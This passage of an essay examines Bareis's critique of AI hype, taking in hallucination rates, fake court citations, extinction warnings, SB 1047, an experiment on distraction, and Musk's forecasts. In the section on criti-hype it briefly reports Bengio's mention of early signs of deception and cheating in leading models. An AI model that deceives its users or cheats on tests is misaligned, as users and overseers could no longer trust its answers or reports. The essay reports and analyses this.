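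GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs in both versions of the test. The result therefore doesn't show how well the bare model calculates, and it doesn't refute a narrow reading of Bareis's remark about arithmetic. But he was telling readers what chatbots are good for, and he contrasted them with programs in the Python programming language, which had long been able to solve such tasks. That contrast loses most of its practical importance once a model can write the program itself.

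His objection to "general purpose AI" has held up less well. The problems ranged from fluid flow to black holes, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. The European Parliament's draft definition, which he quotes, required only that a model could be adapted to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". He answered that the models' abilities were "far from universal", but the definition did not require universality. His own dissertation also mentions chatbots passing exams for which nobody had trained them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they fail outside their domain. He is still right that people should not talk about "the" AI as one thing, because models differ in ability. The weakest of the five models solved 21 of the same 50 problems with web search.

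The remark about general intelligence is harder to assess. It may well be an accurate report of what some researchers thought in 2025, and neither the proof nor the physics test shows that general intelligence has arrived. Chandra and colleagues write that current agents (language models with access to tools) lack a physicist's taste in problems, rarely switch to an easier question when they get stuck, and still need experts to set their direction. They add that these are impressions from their own experience, not a forecast. But the case for calling general intelligence a fiction rested on the idea that language models had reached a ceiling, and the record since 2025 does not support that idea.

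### What current error rates show

His criticism of the early marketing has held up much better. OpenAI invited people to ask anything of a system that had no access to sources and wrote false answers as fluently as true ones. Chatbots still make things up, though how often depends heavily on the model and the question. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's model invented answers 4.2% of the time in a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. That was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. A model can lower this rate by declining to answer, so the figure does not mean that it answered the rest correctly.

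Other results from 2026 are much worse. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Several models gave misinformation, in some cases even after Full Fact had written about the claim. These tests used different questions, so their results can't be combined into a single error rate.

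People also continue to treat chatbots as sources of knowledge, which was Bareis's main worry. Voss cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had identified 1,598 American court cases with citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 cases that did not exist. The increase means that many professionals trusted the output without checking it, almost four years after ChatGPT appeared. It does not mean that the models got worse, since more lawyers use AI than before.

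### Who decides what is implausible

Bareis was thus wrong, or at least far too sweeping, about several things he said language models could not do. These mistakes add to the tension in his concept of hype. The concept requires an implausible promise, yet he dismisses criticism on grounds of plausibility as "missing the point". In the ChatGPT study he judged plausibility himself, based partly on his view of how language models work.

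Bareis does not separate identifying a hype from arguing against it in public, which makes the two positions harder to reconcile. A researcher might need to judge plausibility to identify a hype, while a campaigner who argues about plausibility in public might only give the hyper more attention. In the 2026 interview with Tech Policy Press, Bareis said he dreams of a "hype observatory" that would spot new hypes early and warn policymakers that "this is a hoax". It would look for expectations that have no plausibility given "the empirical facts". That means judging plausibility in public, which would require people who know what the technology can do.

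It would also have to date its judgements. Musk's remark in December 2022 that dangerously strong AI was not far off rested on a few days with a chatbot that made elementary mistakes, but it looks far less absurd after the events of 2026. An observer can fairly call a promise implausible on the evidence available at the time, even if it later comes true, but has to say what that evidence was. A general argument that language models only predict text does not meet this standard, because it would have counted equally against every promise about them, including those that engineers later kept.

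Bareis could avoid much of this trouble with an argument he hinted at in the same interview. The host, Justin Hendrix, asked how researchers of hype keep up with real technical advances. Bareis replied that one must first ask what AI should solve, and doubted that chatbots were an answer to loneliness, inequality or poor infrastructure. He defines hype in terms of an exaggerated development of value, so he could argue that a promise is implausible if the benefits will not arrive, however well the machine works. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute that argument. But he would need evidence about costs and benefits, which he cannot get from studying websites, speeches and newspaper articles.

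His best reply is that researchers can study how a promise circulates whether or not it comes true. He begins the ChatGPT article by setting aside "the plausibility of this trajectory" and asking why the release caused such a frenzy. What GPT-6 Astra can do doesn't change who got to speak, which headlines the *New York Times* chose or why three companies designed sober pages. Someone could also study who spread the news of the Riemann proof and who gained from it, without doubting the proof.

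Bareis could define hype without calling the promised future implausible, as he did in the preprint, where he called it only "opportunistically exaggerated". He added "implausible" in the published version. Dropping that word would not be enough, because "exaggerated" also implies a comparison with what is realistic. Without both words, his definition would be close to Vasterman's neutral one, and he could no longer tell a minister that a promise is empty. He could instead leave that judgement to people who test the systems, and ask them to repeat their tests as the systems change. A 2024 finding about arithmetic would then have needed a new test by 2026, but his account of how a newspaper turned competition into an arms race would not.

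## Extinction warnings as hype, and how Bareis would respond

The fourth building block in Bareis's account of ChatGPT is crossing the line of the normal through talk of salvation and the end of the world. His main examples are two public statements from 2023. In March, well-known researchers and entrepreneurs signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence signed by leading AI scientists and chief executives: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

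### The case against the warnings

Bareis's main objection is that the people warning of catastrophe included those building the technology. A chief executive who says his product could end humanity also tells investors that nobody has ever built anything so powerful, and he becomes someone a worried government has to consult. The warning commits him to little, because nobody can check whether a company has treated extinction as a "global priority". No company paused its work after the March letter, which had more than 31,000 signatures. Bareis mentions that Italy did ban ChatGPT for a month, but over data privacy.

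Meanwhile, he argues, the drama drew public attention away from other questions that needed it: who owns the data and the models, whether a few private companies should control the infrastructure, and what happens to democratic debate when chatbots fill the internet with misinformation. Bareis quotes the scholar Leggett, who compares the corporation itself to an out-of-control superintelligence because it manipulates people to pursue a single goal, a return on capital.

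*Future Fatigue* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes a talk in Barcelona in which Bareis also explained why audiences accept such stories. He argued that AI hype grows where people are tired of democracy and no longer expect it to work. Believing in a machine that will save or destroy everyone spares them the work of building coalitions. Salvaggio adds that critics can do the same when they wait for a market crash to get rid of AI for them.

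Academic writing on AI extinction risk gives Bareis some support. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and closely read 81 papers on AI as an existential risk. Many authors compared AI to a human mind, calculated probabilities for unprecedented events and described AI as an agent that improves itself. Almost none discussed the chips, investment and server farms that such an agent would need, or who owns them. Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so their sample leaves out much of it.

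### "If and then", wishful worries and criti-hype

Bareis takes part of his argument from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who in 2007 criticised speculative ethics about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Nordmann focused on sentences of the form "if this technology becomes possible, then we face that problem". The problem sounds so urgent that people start to discuss solutions and forget that nobody has shown the technology is possible. He called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". In the case of AI, a committee might spend a year discussing how to contain a superintelligence without asking whether anyone can build one.

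The historian David Brock used the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with "the actual agonies of the present". An executive who worries that his software will become too intelligent is worrying about success, and he might find that more pleasant to discuss than the very low pay of the people who label his training data.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts exaggerated claims about a technology and spreads them through its warnings. Bareis makes much the same point in the ChatGPT article, without using the word, when he writes that critics also feed the attention machine. Vinsel mainly criticized academics and journalists, while Bareis mainly criticizes technology executives and the thinkers around them.

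These criticisms weaken as evidence for the "if" accumulates. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that several concerns were "only theoretical until this year". He was speaking at the launch of an international safety report that he chairs, and his examples included early signs of deception and cheating in some leading models. Such behaviour is far less serious than extinction, but when a test shows a model deceiving its users, it provides evidence about a present system, which is the kind of evidence Nordmann complained that speculators skip.

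### The policy effects

Bareis argues that the catastrophe story has already shaped policy. His first example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The signatories' effect on policy is less clear, because the Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the final law still covers present-day uses such as hiring and policing.

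The second is Bengio's role in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the ChatGPT article, Bareis writes that Bengio was named to chair the drafting of the code. The review more accurately describes him as chair of one of the working groups. The finished code has chapters on transparency and copyright as well as safety, so catastrophic risk did not displace everything else.

The third is SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests of the most advanced models, created an oversight board and made large AI companies legally liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis calls the bill's framing odd and quotes a passage about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". His reference for the passage is a legislative committee's analysis, not the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.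 Bareis puts the veto in August in both of his 2026 articles, although the news report he cites for it is dated 29 September.

The bill was vetoed, so it is a weak example of lock-in. It also doesn't fit well with the complaint that extinction talk displaces the regulation of corporate power, since legal liability for big technology companies is a form of such regulation. Bareis quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who thought the bill's priorities were skewed but conceded that its provisions were not "necessarily bad things".

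### Are the speakers opportunists?

The charge of opportunism fits some signatories well. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company within four months. Sam Altman signed the sentence about extinction while OpenAI kept developing its models.

It fits others badly. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. In October 2026, Bengio urged researchers who care about safety to quit the firms that build the most advanced models (Bengio, 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*). He admitted that he had long played down such risks through "motivated reasoning" because he wanted to continue the work he loved. If so, it had been in his interest to stay silent about them. A month earlier, according to Digital Journal's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026),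 a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic left the industry and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

Bareis and his co-authors tell readers to ask whether a speaker has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. Bengio has such an interest, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, and alarm about AI clearly helps an organisation like this raise money. LawZero started with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, as Fortune (2025) reported. It has since received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). But Bengio signed both statements about two years before he founded LawZero, and having a motive to exaggerate does not prove that he exaggerated. To call him a hyper in the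 full sense, Bareis would have to show that Bengio does not care whether his warnings are true.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* treats the warnings as a corporate tactic. It argues that tobacco companies held off regulation by asking for more research, while AI executives follow a new strategy built on existential risk. SB 1047 is an obvious difficulty for the view that the warnings simply serve the industry. The bill came from the organisation behind the extinction statement, and Bareis himself reports that big technology companies lobbied against it.

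A narrower version of the claim is still defensible. Executives can welcome vague talk of extinction, which makes them look powerful and responsible, and still fight a law that would make them pay for damage. On this reading, companies gain from the warnings only until someone turns them into obligations. That would be a reason to demand that people who issue warnings propose precise rules, but not to stop them from speaking.

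Bareis could also set aside the question of motive. In the review, he and his colleagues write that the story of a sudden superintelligence suggests a closing window for action "irrespective of intentionality". A sincere scientist can draw press attention away from data ownership as easily as a cynical executive can. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus similarly argues that, whatever the campaigners wanted, their main achievement was to make AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be.

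This is his best reply, but a sincere warning about extinction is neither opportunistic nor a promise of anything good, so it might have the same effects as hype without meeting his definition of it. He would then need evidence of those effects, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the most visible one, investment, in which ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush of investment made people worry about catastrophe.

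### Opponents on one list

Bareis's list of 17 influential men includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and prominent figures in effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has put a lot of money into preventing catastrophes from AI. Bareis says many on the list are both "followers of the ideology of tech accelerationism" and supporters of effective altruism, and he describes the two as one creed.

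Andreessen and those who warn of extinction are opponents on regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis quote the line "societies, like sharks, grow or die" from Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The manifesto also lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas of a campaign against technology. Andreessen's firm fought SB 1047, while Hinton and Bengio supported it. The review is also wrong to credit the ties between Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance with moving existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

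Bareis has a point that the two camps have something in common. Both expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful, and both tend to discuss it without mentioning the workers and power stations it depends on. That may be enough to group them together in a study of who gets heard, but a legislator deciding how to vote on a bill needs to know that they want opposite things.

### Do warnings crowd out present harms?

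Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention directly. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 mostly American participants, including 1,500 from Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years and how large the impact would be.

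The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the ratings. Because the researchers tested many hypotheses, they adjusted their results to account for false positives.

| What participants rated | Scale | First measurement | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
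| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe.

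This is good evidence that a frightening article doesn't make its readers indifferent to bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants can rate two risks highly in the same minute, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend that morning on anything else. The experiment also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly concludes that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but does not settle what happens to regulation, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

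Bareis's criticism fits the one-sentence extinction statement better than the pause letter. The letter's signatories also asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate all jobs, objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and called for watermarks on synthetic content and liability for harm. Bareis quotes their question about nonhuman minds but leaves these out. His criticism may also fit newspaper coverage of the letter, since headline writers would probably pick the question about nonhuman minds over the call for watermarks.

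The warnings may not even hold public attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that communication about existential risk has failed to produce lasting public engagement, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the warnings risk crowding out other issues mainly among officials, funders and experts. A researcher could look for this effect by counting committee hearings, grants and staff before and after 2023.

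### Ignore the hypers, or question them

Bareis advises ignoring hypers or, better still, not giving them a stage, because praise and criticism both bring them attention. He says anyone who must criticise them should attack "the legitimacy of the speaking position", which means asking why this person gets to predict the future at all. He calls fact-checking a lost battle.

Bareis was less certain in the March 2026 podcast with Tech Policy Press. He gave the example of the claim that AI will go rogue and take over society, and said its critics are "also staging it". He admitted that he and his colleagues are still trying to work out how best to escape hype. Another guest, the South African journalist Marché Arends, thought hype could serve good causes and suggested using "hype to fight hype", for instance with Facebook advertisements telling users that Meta is lying to them.

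A free online course makes the advice easier to follow. Bareis created it with Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, Johannes Klingebiel of Media Lab Bayern and Steffen Leidel of DW Akademie, part of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Human-IST announced the course in April (*Hype Literacy Toolkit*, 2026). It is meant mainly for journalists, students and academics, and aims to teach hype literacy, the ability to recognise hype, see who gains from it and respond to it.

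The announcement gives six rules for covering technology. Journalists should look for sources who do not profit from its success, and should not assume that their own experience is typical. They should ask who benefits, and not set "critics" against "experts" as if critics had no expertise. They should find out what data supports a prediction and whether that data is independent, and check how similar claims turned out in the past.

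None of these rules requires a journalist to ignore anyone. The rule about data also requires them to check the facts, which Bareis elsewhere treats as irrelevant. This inconsistency improves the course, because a reporter who asked only about interests could not recognise a true claim from a source with something to gain.

### A forecast from Elon Musk

The podcast opens with a recording of Musk that is a good test case for Bareis's questions. Musk tells the investor Larry Fink that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and by the end of 2027 at the latest. He expects it to be smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031.

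The speakers are Musk, who runs companies that develop AI, and Fink, who heads BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. In the recording, Fink's only response is "Wow", and nobody present has the job of doubting the forecast. Musk stands to gain from being believed, because he needs capital for chips and data centres, and an investor who believes him has a reason to invest quickly. His record also matters, since in April 2024 he expected AI to overtake the smartest human by the end of 2025.

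Perhaps the most useful question is which futures Musk leaves out. He presents progress as a timetable, with no place for a legislature that limits the technology, a shortage of electricity, or a public that would rather spend the money on hospitals. He also leaves out a future in which AI surpasses experts at some kinds of work and remains unreliable at others.

These answers give a listener good reasons not to take Musk's word for it, but they do not show that he is wrong, because his companies would need the money whether AI passed every human next year or stalled tomorrow. To find out whether he is right, somebody has to define "smarter than any human", choose tasks that represent it and test the models against the best people. The physics test described earlier did something like this, but only for one field and for problems with a definite answer.

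### If the warning is true

An editor who follows the advice to ignore hypers, and so refuses a stage to people who predict disaster, will also refuse it to someone who is right. In the essay *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk makes a related argument against a *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about AI doomsday. The former director argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention, and also asks why society could not care about short-term and long-term risks together.

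Nordmann's critique is a partial answer. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to justify attention at almost any probability, so the size of the harm cannot replace evidence that it might happen. But this is an argument for examining the evidence, which an editor cannot do while ignoring the person who presents it. Bareis's other suggestion, to challenge the speaking position, does not solve the problem either, because Hinton and Bengio helped to invent the methods behind today's AI, which gives them knowledge that few others have as well as a reputation they can exploit.

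In October 2026, more than three years after the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that the signatories also want AI breaches made public, after several prominent cybersecurity incidents. A newsroom that followed Bareis's advice literally would have had to ignore a demand to disclose present harms because of who signed it. Its reporters could have followed the rules of Bareis's own course instead by covering the letter, mentioning LawZero's funding, and asking security specialists with nothing to gain whether the incidents were as serious as the scientists believed.
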